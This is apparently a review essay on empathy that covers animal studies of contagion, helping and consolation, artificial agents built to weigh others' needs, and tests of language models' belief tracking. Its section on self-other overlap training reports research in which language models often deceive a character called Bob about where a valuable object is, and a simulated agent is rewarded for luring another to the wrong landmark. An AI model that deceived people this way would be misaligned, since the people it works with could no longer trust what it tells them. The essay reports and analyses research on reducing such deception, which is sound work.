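The best-known account of empathy in animals is the perception-action model, which Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed in 2002. In this model, attending to another's state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state, of the situation and of the other individual. Unless something inhibits them, these representations prepare or produce the bodily responses that go with the state. Preston and de Waal call everything that works this way empathy, and they arrange its forms like a Russian doll, with each layer depending on the ones inside it. Contagion and mimicry are at the core, concern and consolation surround them, and perspective taking and targeted helping form the outer layer.

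In this model, the match is between representations and need not show in behaviour. The model is therefore hard to test by watching animals, because an animal that stays calm while observing another may have inhibited its response.

Adriaense, Koski and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the comparative study of empathy and related phenomena in animals*, object that the layers don't always occur together. Ants free trapped nestmates without any evidence of perspective taking, and chimpanzees sometimes take another's perspective without helping. Researchers who study consolation or helping also often assume without checking that contagion underlies it. Newen and colleagues likewise reject the strictly linear order. In an alternative model by Shinya Yamamoto, matching others, understanding them and helping them are separate factors that can combine. If he is right, researchers can't infer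 understanding from matching, or matching from helping.

In *Empathy is not in our genes*, Heyes accepts that people and many animals automatically catch others' emotions, but denies that they inherit a mechanism for it. In her Learned Matching account, a crying baby hears her own cries while feeling distress, and comes to associate the two. Someone else's crying can then distress her. The baby can't see her own face, so she learns what her feelings look like from people who react to events as she does or who imitate her. Heyes cites a study in which babies and caregivers matched each other's behaviour about once a minute when face to face. In 79 per cent of cases, the caregiver was imitating the baby.

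The same kind of learning can also produce mismatched feelings. In a 1982 experiment that Heyes describes, the sight of another person in distress repeatedly coincided with something pleasant for the observer. After 16 trials, observers' faces and bodily reactions suggested indifference, or even envy or sadism. If Heyes is right, people usually match each other's feelings because their experiences have usually coincided. They have learned to link a feeling to a kind of sound or face, rather than to a particular individual.

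*Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* reports that rats that have never had electric shocks still freeze if another rat receives many strong ones, though experience of shocks strengthens the response. Heyes therefore goes too far in writing that rodents freeze at the sight of another's shocks only if they have had shocks themselves. Heyes could reply that the unshocked rats may have learned from other frights they shared with their cagemates.

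Both sides can explain why animals often respond more to a familiar companion. De Waal and Preston think that matching evolved for life in close relationships, whereas Heyes points out that cagemates have had more chances to learn because they have been frightened together more often. An animal that responds more to one companion than to another may therefore only have learned that companion's cues better.

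### Contagious crying

Newborn babies tend to cry when they hear another baby crying. In 1971, Simner found that they cried more at a newborn's cry than at white noise, a synthetic cry or the cry of an older infant. Psychologists long took this response as a first form of empathy. Heyes thinks it is odd that babies would cry less at an older infant's cry if they were responding to distress, since older infants are distressed too. The difference makes sense if babies associate distress with the sound of their own crying, which is more like another newborn's. Simner also found some evidence that newborns cried most at recordings of themselves.

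*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites other experiments in which infants did distinguish their own recorded cries from another infant's. Heyes suspects that novelty explains one of these results, because the babies had produced their own recorded cries only 30 seconds before the test. In any case, a baby who can tell two sounds apart does not necessarily know that one of them expresses someone else's distress.

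Babies may react to crying because it is an unpleasant noise. In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, two-year-olds reacted about as negatively to white noise with the acoustic properties of crying as to a crying baby. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, tested this explanation with 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months, 256 in Uganda and 57 in Britain. Each baby sat on its mother's lap and heard a minute of crying and, in a separate trial, a minute of laughing, babbling, or a siren whose loudness rose and fell like that of crying.

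On a scale from 0 to 3, the babies showed 0.16 more distress at crying than at the siren. Nose temperature, which changes with emotional arousal, changed about a quarter of a degree more for crying than for the siren, and 0.12 degrees more than for babbling. So the babies were probably not just reacting to an unpleasant noise or to a human voice. But nose temperature changed as much for laughing as for crying, so it can't show which emotion they felt. The evidence that they matched the crying baby's distress therefore rests on a small difference in how upset they looked. Vreden and colleagues were looking for contagion, and a modelled relation would have been hard to detect with recordings of strangers whom the babies could not help.

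Children usually begin to help people in distress after their first birthday, often while still upset themselves. Over time they become less upset, and their help becomes more suitable. Suitable help is better evidence that a child models the other person in relation to herself. A toddler who offers a crying friend her own blanket may have noticed that he needs comfort, but one who fetches her friend's blanket has also noticed that different things comfort them. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* dates the first signs of concern to about three months, so comforting may come later partly because young babies can't do much for anyone.

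Most children also start to recognise themselves in a mirror during their second year, and researchers have used this as a sign of the self-other distinction. Adriaense and colleagues doubt that the mirror test establishes this distinction in animals. The same doubt applies to children, because a child can know which body is hers without knowing which of two feelings is hers.

*The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports nursery observations that fit the Russian doll model poorly. Younger toddlers rarely caught another child's distress, older ones never did, and apparent indifference was more common than contagion. If contagion fades before the more complex forms of empathy appear, it is unclear how it could be their foundation. However, children who hear crying all day may have got used to it.

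### Freeing a trapped rat

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues locked a rat in a plastic tube and let another rat move freely around it. The free rats learned to open the tube. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the likelihood of opening was 77 per cent with a trapped rat inside and 10 per cent with an empty tube. Ben-Ami Bartal's team concluded that the free rats were responding to the trapped rat's distress. Critics have suggested that the free rats wanted company, or wanted to enter the tube themselves because it resembles a burrow.

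To rule out a desire for company as the motive, the team arranged the door so that the trapped rat escaped to a place further from its rescuer. The free rats still opened it, but they had already learned to do so, and two other research groups found that untrained rats did not continue opening it. Habit is a plausible explanation. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had repeatedly freed a companion went on opening the box when it was empty. Continuing to act without the cue is therefore evidence of a modelled relation only if the target still needs help.

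Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, used a version of the experiment in which the rats had no contact after the release. The rats still freed each other, and did not need activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region associated with reward, to do so. This is good evidence that rats don't help only for company, although it conflicts with the earlier failures to find such helping.

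*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) reports that rats freed strangers of their own strain as they did cagemates, but freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. The rats apparently distinguished between strains more than between individuals. In Ruzal's version of the experiment, however, rats freed members of their own group and of another group equally, so the preference in the 2014 study may have reflected whose company the rats wanted.

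Nugroho and colleagues doubt that the trapped rat is distressed. They shut rats in a tube for at least 18 minutes in each of four sessions. In a fifth session, when the tube stayed open, the rats spent more time in and near it than expected by chance. Rats might still dislike being stuck in a burrow, even if they like one they can leave. But if the trapped rats were content, any distress in their rescuers did not match what the trapped rats felt, though it could still have been about them, as Ana's fear was about Ben when he was calm. Nugroho and colleagues also mention an experiment with a much smaller cylinder, in which the trapped rats clearly suffered and the free rats avoided them.

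Other experiments suggest that helpers must be upset themselves. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats given an anti-anxiety drug opened the tube for chocolate but not for a trapped cagemate. They could still open the door, so the drug seems to have removed their reason for helping, unless it also made them less interested in company.

The clearest evidence that helping depends on the target's needs comes from experiments with water. Rats opened a door for a companion in a pool, but not when the pool was dry. Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping behavior in prairie voles* that voles opened a door faster over successive sessions for a soaked companion, but not for a dry one. Voles that only wanted company should have learned equally well in both cases. But a soaked vole probably also looks, smells and sounds different, and opening the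 door may end something the observer finds unpleasant.

### Grooming, licking and tongue-pulling

In tests of consolation, the observer does not need to see what upset the other animal. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* (2026), researchers took a mouse away from its companion for 30 minutes and either restrained it or left it in an empty cage. When the mouse returned, its companion groomed it more if it had been restrained. Both groups had been away for the same time, so the extra grooming was not just a greeting.

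*The role of the prefrontal cortex in social interactions of animal models* describes how voles also groom partners that have received foot-shocks. This grooming depends partly on the anterior cingulate, the region that often responds when people see someone in pain. *Role of oxytocin in the control of stress and food intake* reports that oxytocin receptors there are involved in consolation. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced grooming in mandarin voles by inhibiting the nerve endings that release serotonin in the anterior cingulate.

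It is less clear whether the response depends on who the target is. In *Paraventricular thalamic nucleus plays a critical role in consolation and anxious behaviors*, mice groomed familiar companions more than strangers after surgery. But familiarity made no difference in the restraint experiment. In *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*, Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues (2025) unexpectedly saw mice groom distressed strangers.

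Mice adjust their help to what is wrong with a companion. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) reports that they groom various parts of a stressed companion's body but lick an injured companion's wound. This looks like care for a particular need, but the look or smell of the wound may also prompt the licking. Researchers could test this by numbing the wound so that it looked and smelled the same but no longer hurt. If the mice licked it just as much, they would probably be responding to the wound rather than the pain.

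*A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary from October 2026, discusses experiments by Geng and colleagues that link sharing another animal's state with caring for it. A mouse near a familiar companion in pain entered a similar state, and the hormone vasopressin, acting in the amygdala, promoted grooming and wound-licking. Levels of a stress hormone then fell in both animals, so the carer was also relieving its own stress. This makes it hard to tell for whose sake it acted.

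*Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (2025) reports that mice pulled at the tongues of anaesthetised cagemates, which woke up sooner as a result. An unconscious mouse presumably feels nothing, so if the others were trying to revive it, they were relating to it without matching anything it felt. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, questions whether the mice intended to help and warns against interpreting them as if they were people. They may have been investigating an oddly unresponsive companion, and waking it may have been a side effect.

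### Neurons that respond to another rat's pain

Human brain scans cannot show whether the same neurons respond to felt and observed pain. To find out, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, put electrodes into the brains of 17 rats. Each rat watched another receive foot-shocks, felt a painful laser on its own paws or tail, and heard a tone it had learned to fear because shocks had accompanied it.

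Of 84 neurons that the researchers could isolate and follow, 59 responded more when the other rat received a shock than when the shock went to an empty grid beside it. Some also responded to the observer's own experiences:

| Response to the observer's own experience | Neurons, out of 59 |
|---|---|
| Painful laser only | 25 |
| Feared tone only | 11 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 20 |

Carrillo and colleagues then trained a statistical model to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from 69 neurons. Without further training, its estimates also tracked the strength of the laser on the observer's own body (a correlation of 0.66). A model trained on the laser could not estimate the other rat's shocks (0.13), so the neural code for the two is only partly shared. But when the researchers used just the 11 suitable neurons that responded to both, a model trained on either one could estimate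 the other.

When they temporarily silenced this region in six other rats, the rats froze much less at another's shocks than eight control rats did, but the two groups froze equally at the tone. The region therefore helps produce the response to another's shocks. The observers did not jump when the shocked rats jumped, so they were not copying movements. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* adds that observers freeze more when the other rat freezes more, but not at the same moments, which suggests that they catch an emotion and not just a movement.

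This is stronger evidence of a match than human scans provide, although Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons might respond to arousal or importance instead of pain. They also point out that a rat could catch another's pain in this way without understanding that the pain belongs to that particular rat. The response stopped when the shock hurt no rat, but so did the squeaking and jumping, so the experiment did not show whether the neurons were responding to the other rat's pain or only to these signs of it.

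### Controls that could rule out contagion

Most of the controls in these experiments rule out other explanations but not contagion. For example, in *Novel unconditioned prosocial behavior in prairie voles*, Stetzik, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) gave voles a choice between a companion wearing a loose tether and an object resembling the tether. A vole that spent more time trying to remove the tether from its companion was probably not interested only in the tether. But a vole that caught its companion's distress, and pulled at the tether to relieve its own distress, would pass this test, as well as the tests with a dry companion or with no contact afterwards.

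To rule out contagion as well, researchers would have to separate the target's need from its signs of distress. They could let a rat watch one cagemate enter a flooded compartment and another enter a dry one. A screen would then block the sight, sound and smell of both cagemates, and the rat could open one door. If it chooses the soaked cagemate, it is acting on what it remembers about that cagemate, because it can no longer detect any distress. On other trials, the researchers could play recorded squeaks from the dry compartment, which should attract a rat with only a reflexive response. The first few choices would matter most, since over many trials a rat could learn to open the flooded side without thinking about who is in it.

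A rat could pass this test without feeling anything, so researchers would have to check separately whether its emotional state matches its companion's. Carrillo's rats could not help the rat receiving shocks, and experiments on helping often don't measure the helper's emotional state. Carrillo and colleagues suggest switching off the mirror neurons to see whether rats become less willing to help. Doing this during the test with the screen could show whether a rat that remembers a companion's need must also share its distress before it will help.

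## Artificial agents built to model others

Switching off a rat's mirror neurons could show whether the rat must share a companion's distress before it helps, provided that the operation changed nothing else. Researchers who build artificial agents can isolate a mechanism more easily, by deleting one term from an equation and running the experiment again. If agents with a certain mechanism share food and otherwise identical agents without it do not, adding the mechanism is enough to produce sharing in that setting. This result would not show that rats or people share food for the same reason, or that the agents feel anything.

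Many builders have aimed for agents that respond suitably to a person's emotions without sharing or understanding them. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews robots and animated characters that detect a person's emotion and display a suitable expression. A character can do this by following a simple rule, such as showing a sad face when the person frowns. Estimating the person's state takes more than such a rule, and using that estimate to decide what to bring about is a further step. That decision need not favor the other party. A chess program, for example, estimates its opponent's plans very well but uses the estimate only to win.

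### Sharing food

Lim and Yalçin suggest that a low battery could be a robot's equivalent of hunger. Yoshida and Man (2025) built simulated agents on a similar idea in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Each agent has an energy level, and its need grows as that level moves away from a set point. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour those that bring more reward. The reward is any reduction in need.

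The simplest experiment imitates one in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping, and it stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

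| Version | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's need counts towards its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food; short runs |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes, at half weight | Passed food often but indiscriminately; long runs |
| Full | Yes | Yes, at half weight | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low; long runs |

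Knowing about the Partner's need made no difference unless that need also counted towards the Possessor's own, a link Yoshida and Man call homeostatic coupling. They found the same pattern in a corridor where the Possessor had to fetch food for a trapped Partner. In an open field, where an accident could leave either agent unable to move, only coupled agents learned to bring each other food.

The failure of the cognitive version is less informative than it looks, because by Yoshida and Man's own analysis, eating is always the best choice for a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy. No information about the Partner could have made passing food worthwhile. Coupling changes the reward itself. The reward is the reduction in total need, so adding half the Partner's need to the Possessor's is mathematically the same as giving the Possessor half a point for each point of relief to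 the Partner. Zhang and Hackel's participants were similarly rewarded when a cartoon character was happy, but they still cared about the character after the rewards stopped.

The affective Possessor is a little like someone who catches distress in a crowd. The Partner's need adds to its own, but it has no separate information about the Partner's state, so it passes food too often. The full version keeps the two agents' states separate, which gives it a simple modelled relation to the Partner. It helps because its need is coupled to the Partner's, and it uses its observations of the Partner to decide when.

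Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the pattern with a small, hand-written controller that plans ahead instead of learning. Coupled agents carried food along a corridor to a partner, which ended with an energy level of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The helper ended with less energy, 0.605 instead of 0.745. Removing the coupling stopped the helping, as did feeding the helper an incorrect value for the partner's energy. When living and moving used more energy, however, no coupling strength Sanyal tried saved the partner in time. Sanyal does not claim that the agent empathises, and allows that observation alone might lead to helping in richer systems.

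### How accurate must the estimate be?

Sanyal's incorrect signal stopped the helping, which suggests that coupling needs some accuracy to produce help. A small calculation shows how much. Suppose an agent's need is the square of its energy deficit. The agent has a deficit of 0.2 and its partner has a deficit of 0.8, so their needs are 0.04 and 0.64. One portion of food lowers the eater's deficit by 0.2. If the agent eats, its own need falls by 0.04, to zero. If it passes the food, its partner's need falls by 0.28, to 0.36. An agent that gives its partner's need no weight will therefore eat, while an agent that weights both needs equally will pass the food.

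If the agent can't observe its partner's deficit, it has to act on an estimate, *e*. It expects passing the food to reduce the partner's need by *e*² − (*e* − 0.2)², or 0.4*e* − 0.04, which is more than 0.04 whenever *e* is above 0.2. An estimate of 0.5 is wrong but does no harm, because the agent expects a reduction of 0.16 and passes the food, as it would if it knew the true deficit. With an estimate of 0.1, it expects no reduction, since the food would turn a deficit of 0.1 into an equally bad surplus, so it eats the food itself and its partner starves.

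With Yoshida and Man's weight of one half, the estimate would have to exceed 0.3. An agent that gives its partner more weight can therefore underestimate the partner's need by more and still help.

An error that is harmless in one decision may cause harm in later ones. For example, an agent might always underestimate its partner's deficit by 0.3. If we ignore the energy that both use over time, the partner's deficit after two portions is 0.4 but the agent's estimate is 0.1, so the agent stops one portion too early. An agent whose estimate is stuck at 0.5 keeps passing food to a partner that is already full. To help well over time, an agent needs an estimate that changes with the partner's state, even if the estimate is never exactly right.

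Yoshida and Man also ran experiments in which the Possessor had to estimate the Partner's energy. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned a decoder that inferred energy from expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expressions, much as people, according to simulation theory, use their own minds to understand others. This worked because both agents had the same expression-generating network. The Possessor would probably misread a partner that expressed hunger differently, as people may misread each other in the double empathy problem.

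For comparison, some Possessors had a decoder with random settings that they never trained. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the corridor:

| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, observing expressions | 356 | 368 |
| Cognitive, observing decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full, observing expressions | 2,625 | 1,125 |
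| Full, observing decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Training more than doubled survival in the full version, but results in the affective version varied too much to be sure that it helped. Even with an untrained decoder, coupled agents kept their partners alive several times longer than uncoupled agents did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and leave the explanation open, though they suspect it has to do with energy being continuous in the corridor, since an untrained decoder did not help in the simpler food-sharing task. Perhaps a random decoder gives the wrong number, but one that still changes as the Partner gets hungrier, and in some runs it happens to change in the right direction.

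It is hard to say whether a coupled agent matches its partner. The partner's need becomes part of the agent's own, which is a kind of sharing. But the agent does not become hungry in the way its partner is, because its own energy level does not change. In the worked example, the total need with equal weights is 0.68, and it would also be 0.68 if the agent were starving and its partner nearly full, so one cannot tell from the total alone whose need it is.

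### Starting from oneself

A decoder trained on an agent's own expressions estimates how hungry another agent is. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had agents estimate how well others were doing overall. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then applied this model to what another agent saw and did to estimate the reward it would have earned in the other's place. The agents used these estimates in a social preference, such as a dislike of inequality or a wish for others to do well.

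The agents played three games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In Escape Room, the others can get out only if a few agents accept a penalty for pulling a lever. In Clean Up, apples keep growing only if someone cleans a river, which brings the cleaner no reward. In both games, the best of these agents did as well as agents that could see the others' true rewards. With a dislike of inequality, they produced more than those agents in Clean Up and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. In the third game, Commons Harvest, agents must leave some apples unpicked so that more will grow. The agents that saw true rewards produced the most in this game, but almost all of the extra went to a single agent.

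In the main experiments, every agent earned the same reward for the same event, so an agent could learn what an apple was worth to others from what it was worth to itself. If rewards differ, the method estimates only what the observer would have earned, which is projection. An agent rewarded for eating apples would estimate a high reward for any agent eating one, even an agent that got nothing from apples. An agent that only cleans may also stop learning about apples, so Mohamed and colleagues had each agent replay its past rewards. The agent then draws on its past experience, much as the walker understands her companion's vertigo by remembering her own.

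Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, built a system that first models another agent on itself, then adjusts that model. They began by training an agent to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid. One part of its network worked out the state of the grid from what the agent saw, another predicted the result of each action, and a third rated how good the resulting states were. The system started with this network and watched a different agent, which had learned to head for the lower-left edge. The system could learn about that agent's actions and goal only from what it saw in the grid, where a decoy also moved at random.

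The system learned by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it performs. The main part of the loss is the gap between what happened next in the grid and what the system would predict if an agent with the perceptions and preferences it had inferred were choosing the actions. Another part penalises the system for spreading its predictions over many actions. The remaining parts penalise each piece of the network for moving away from its starting point. In effect, the system treats the other agent as like itself until the evidence outweighs these penalties, much as simulation theorists say people do.

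To test what the system had learned, Kuhn and colleagues had it play the edge game itself, using the preferences it had inferred. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched. They conclude that it had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy. That is plausible, but a random walk has no overall direction, so a system that had learned only that things in this grid tend to drift to the lower left might also have done well. Kuhn and colleagues also did not compare their system with one that started from random settings, so it is unclear how much its own network helped.

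Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The grid was small and fully visible, it contained one decoy and one real agent, and they had chosen a starting agent similar in structure to its target. The system also only makes estimates about the other agent, and nothing in it makes that agent's success matter. Kuhn and colleagues hope eventually to combine both agents' policies into a joint one, which they think would give the system a tendency to care.

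### Prediction and concern in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) gave agents separate settings for predicting a partner and for weighing the partner's results. The agents used active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions it expects to lead to preferred outcomes and may also favor actions that give it information. They repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

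A number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent cares about its partner. The agent gives the partner's points weight λ and its own points weight 1 − λ. If the partner is certain to cooperate, an agent that cooperates rather than defects gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3, so cooperating is worthwhile only if 3λ is more than 2(1 − λ), or λ is above 0.4. If the partner is certain to defect, the agent gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4, so λ needs to be above only 0.2. The simulation results matched this quite well. When the two agents had the same λ, both cooperated in half of the rounds at a λ of about 0.40, and in more than 80 per cent by 0.50.

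Predicting the partner did not produce cooperation when λ was zero, even when the agent learned about its partner as they played. Better prediction helped slightly near the threshold. Most of these comparisons used agents that looked only one round ahead. Looking further ahead greatly increased cooperation with a partner that reciprocated, so cooperation did not depend on concern alone.

The arithmetic also explains why a caring agent is easy to exploit. An agent with a λ of 0.6 cooperated with a partner that had no concern for it, and the partner defected and earned 5 points more per round. The agent's problem was not that it misjudged the partner, because accurately predicting defection makes cooperation more attractive to such an agent. It gives up fewer points by cooperating, and the partner gains more. To protect itself, the agent would have to reduce its concern for a partner that exploits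 it, but Albarracin and colleagues kept λ fixed.

They call λ empathic concern and say that they have not modelled the sharing of feelings. In de Vignemont and Jacob's terms, λ represents a rather indiscriminate sympathy. The agent represents its partner with a model of the same form as its own, but it does not really simulate the partner, because it predicts the partner's actions with a separate module instead of running its own decision process on the partner's situation.

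### Training self and other to overlap

An earlier method works on a network's internal activity instead of its rewards. Drawing on the finding that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own pain and to other people's, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to create a similar overlap in artificial systems. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), they gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they concerned. In one prompt, the model itself plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. They trained the model to reduce the difference between its internal activations for the two prompts, measured at one layer of the network.

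This work reduces the distance between representations of self and other, which increases their overlap. Kuhn and colleagues, who cite it as an inspiration, mistakenly write that it reduces the overlap.

In the test, both the model and Bob want a valuable object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues compared three models before and after training:

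| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training also carried over to scenarios with different wording or a different story, but not always. In a treasure hunt scenario, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob, while Mistral still deceived him more than 99 per cent of the time.

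Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the training had simply merged self and other, which should have left the models unable to tell what Bob believed. In their scenario, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places. Two of the models still always answered correctly when asked where Bob thought the object was, and the largest was right 95 per cent of the time. The models therefore kept at least a basic self-other distinction.

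The results are weaker evidence of anything like concern for Bob. A model asked to suggest a room to itself will name the one with the valuable object. If training makes it process the request about Bob in the same way, it may name that room for Bob too. It would then be honest through projection, which works here because Bob wants the object too.

Their other experiment supports this simpler explanation. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent, which did not, tended to follow blue. Blue earned a reward for luring red to the wrong landmark. Carauleanu and colleagues took blue's activations when red was out of range (the "self" condition) and again after altering the same observation to put red nearby (the "other" condition). Training the two sets of activations to be similar made blue behave almost like an agent with no incentive to deceive. But this training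 also rewarded blue for processing the scene as if red were not there, and an agent that ignores red will head straight for the goal.

Kuhn and colleagues object that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on correctly identifying a network's representations of self and other. More recent evidence suggests that language models distinguish the two in at least one respect. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes an internal direction, found across 25 models, that responds much more to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering.

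### Would caring arise by default?

The agents that shared food or cooperated did so because researchers had designed them to give weight to other agents' results. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) argues that an agent could come to care about others without such a design, as a side effect of learning what is good for itself. An agent can't experience every situation, so it has to predict the reward of a new situation from similar ones. It will probably represent "I am eating chocolate" and "she is eating chocolate" in similar ways, since separate concepts for itself and for everyone else would take about twice as much memory and data. If it has learned to predict a reward when it eats chocolate, it may then also predict one when she does.

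By this account, empathy begins as a mistake in predicting one's own reward. It should be stronger towards those who resemble the agent, and Millidge points out that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to ours. Millidge separates empathy from understanding other minds. A perfect planner might simulate someone's thoughts in detail and feel nothing about their distress.

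A reader objected in the discussion below the essay that the mistake should not last, because each time the agent sees someone else eating chocolate and predicts a reward, no chocolate arrives and the error corrects the prediction. Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, develops this objection by comparing tofu with feta, two foods that look alike and can be picked up with a fork. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, but only until the first bite, and no adult likes feta *because* they like tofu. Byrnes argues that eating tofu yourself and watching your friend Ahmed eat it differ at least as much, since only one fills you up. He concludes that the brain can learn to tell them apart just as easily, and to value one without valuing the other.

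Byrnes concedes that some spillover may occur very early in life. For example, a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. Byrnes also accepts that the concepts still overlap later, because thinking about Ahmed's happiness and about your own presumably uses some of the same neurons. But this overlap does not by itself make you want Ahmed to be happy. Byrnes thinks that requires a specific evolved mechanism in the brain, which might use the overlap.

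In replying, Millidge concedes much of Byrnes's case. People do become less sensitive to others' feelings after seeing them often, as the objection predicts. Where empathy lasts, Millidge suggests, the brain may detect the spillover and add a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The added reward would then be what keeps empathy going. Millidge also agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, but presents it as something designers could build on.

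One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that the spillover could last without any special mechanism. In a very social environment, other people's well-being often predicts your own, so the error that would correct the spillover may seldom occur. Heyes similarly thinks that people learn to match each other's feelings because their experiences usually coincide. Byrnes replied to the reader that people readily drop habits that are no longer useful. As a child, Byrnes was not allowed to drive, but started without hesitation once old enough. By the same reasoning, children who cared about their parents only because they depended on them should stop caring when they can support themselves.

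Experiments with artificial agents give Byrnes some support. Yoshida and Man's cognitive agents could observe their partner's energy while learning from their own rewards, but they did not develop lasting concern for the partner. This is a weak test of Millidge's idea, though, because the networks were small and received the partner's energy as a separate input, so training put little pressure on them to represent the two agents' states alike. Mohamed and colleagues fitted each agent's reward model only to that agent's own rewards. To produce concern for others, they had to apply the model from the other agent's point of view and add the result to the agent's learning signal. Byrnes thinks an added mechanism of this general kind is necessary.

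A more direct test would train agents with purely selfish rewards in a richer world, with each agent using a single network to represent both itself and others. Researchers could check repeatedly during training whether an agent's reward model responds to another agent's gains. Byrnes would expect a response early in training that soon disappears. If the response lasted even though the agent could easily tell whose gains they were, Millidge's original argument would look much stronger.

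The spillover depends on the agent partly confusing itself with someone else, so a better self-other distinction should weaken it. Yoshida and Man's full version did not have this problem because it gave weight to the Partner's need even though it could distinguish that need from its own.

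## Tests of language models

Yoshida and Man knew how much each of their agents cared about its partner because they had written that weight into its reward. No one writes such a weight into a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns to predict text that people have written, and further training turns it into an assistant. To find out whether it does anything like empathy, researchers can test its answers, ask people to rate its replies, measure and alter its internal activity, or observe what it does during a task. A model can do very well on one of these tests and badly on another.

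### Judging beliefs and emotions

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children can track what someone else believes. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new such tasks, so that models could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another study from 2024 found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief tasks and better than them at recognising irony.

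Tomer Ullman had already given a reason to distrust such scores. In 2023 he altered some tasks so that the character no longer had a false belief, for instance by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, passed the original version but gave the same answer to the altered one, as though the character could not see the popcorn. It had apparently learned the usual pattern of stories about mislabelled bags.

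OpenAI has since replaced both models. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave GPT-5, from August 2025, a task much like the one about Vicki's violin. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100 per cent that the owner would look where she had left the object. The adults Birch and Bloom tested in 2007 did worse because knowing that the object had been moved influenced their answers. The older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave markedly different answers from GPT-5.

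GPT-5's perfect score is hard to interpret. Simulation theorists count leaks of people's own knowledge into their judgements about others as evidence that people simulate each other, and GPT-5 shows no such leaks. It may completely quarantine what it knows, or it may reach the answer without simulating anyone, as the super-reasoner Rosanna constructs her image of a banana. The experiment may also have been in its training data, although the researchers varied the names, colours and objects. GPT-5 did less well on the more varied material in *OmniToM* (2026), which tests how well models can state characters' beliefs explicitly. Its scores ranged from 73 to 96 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often scored higher.

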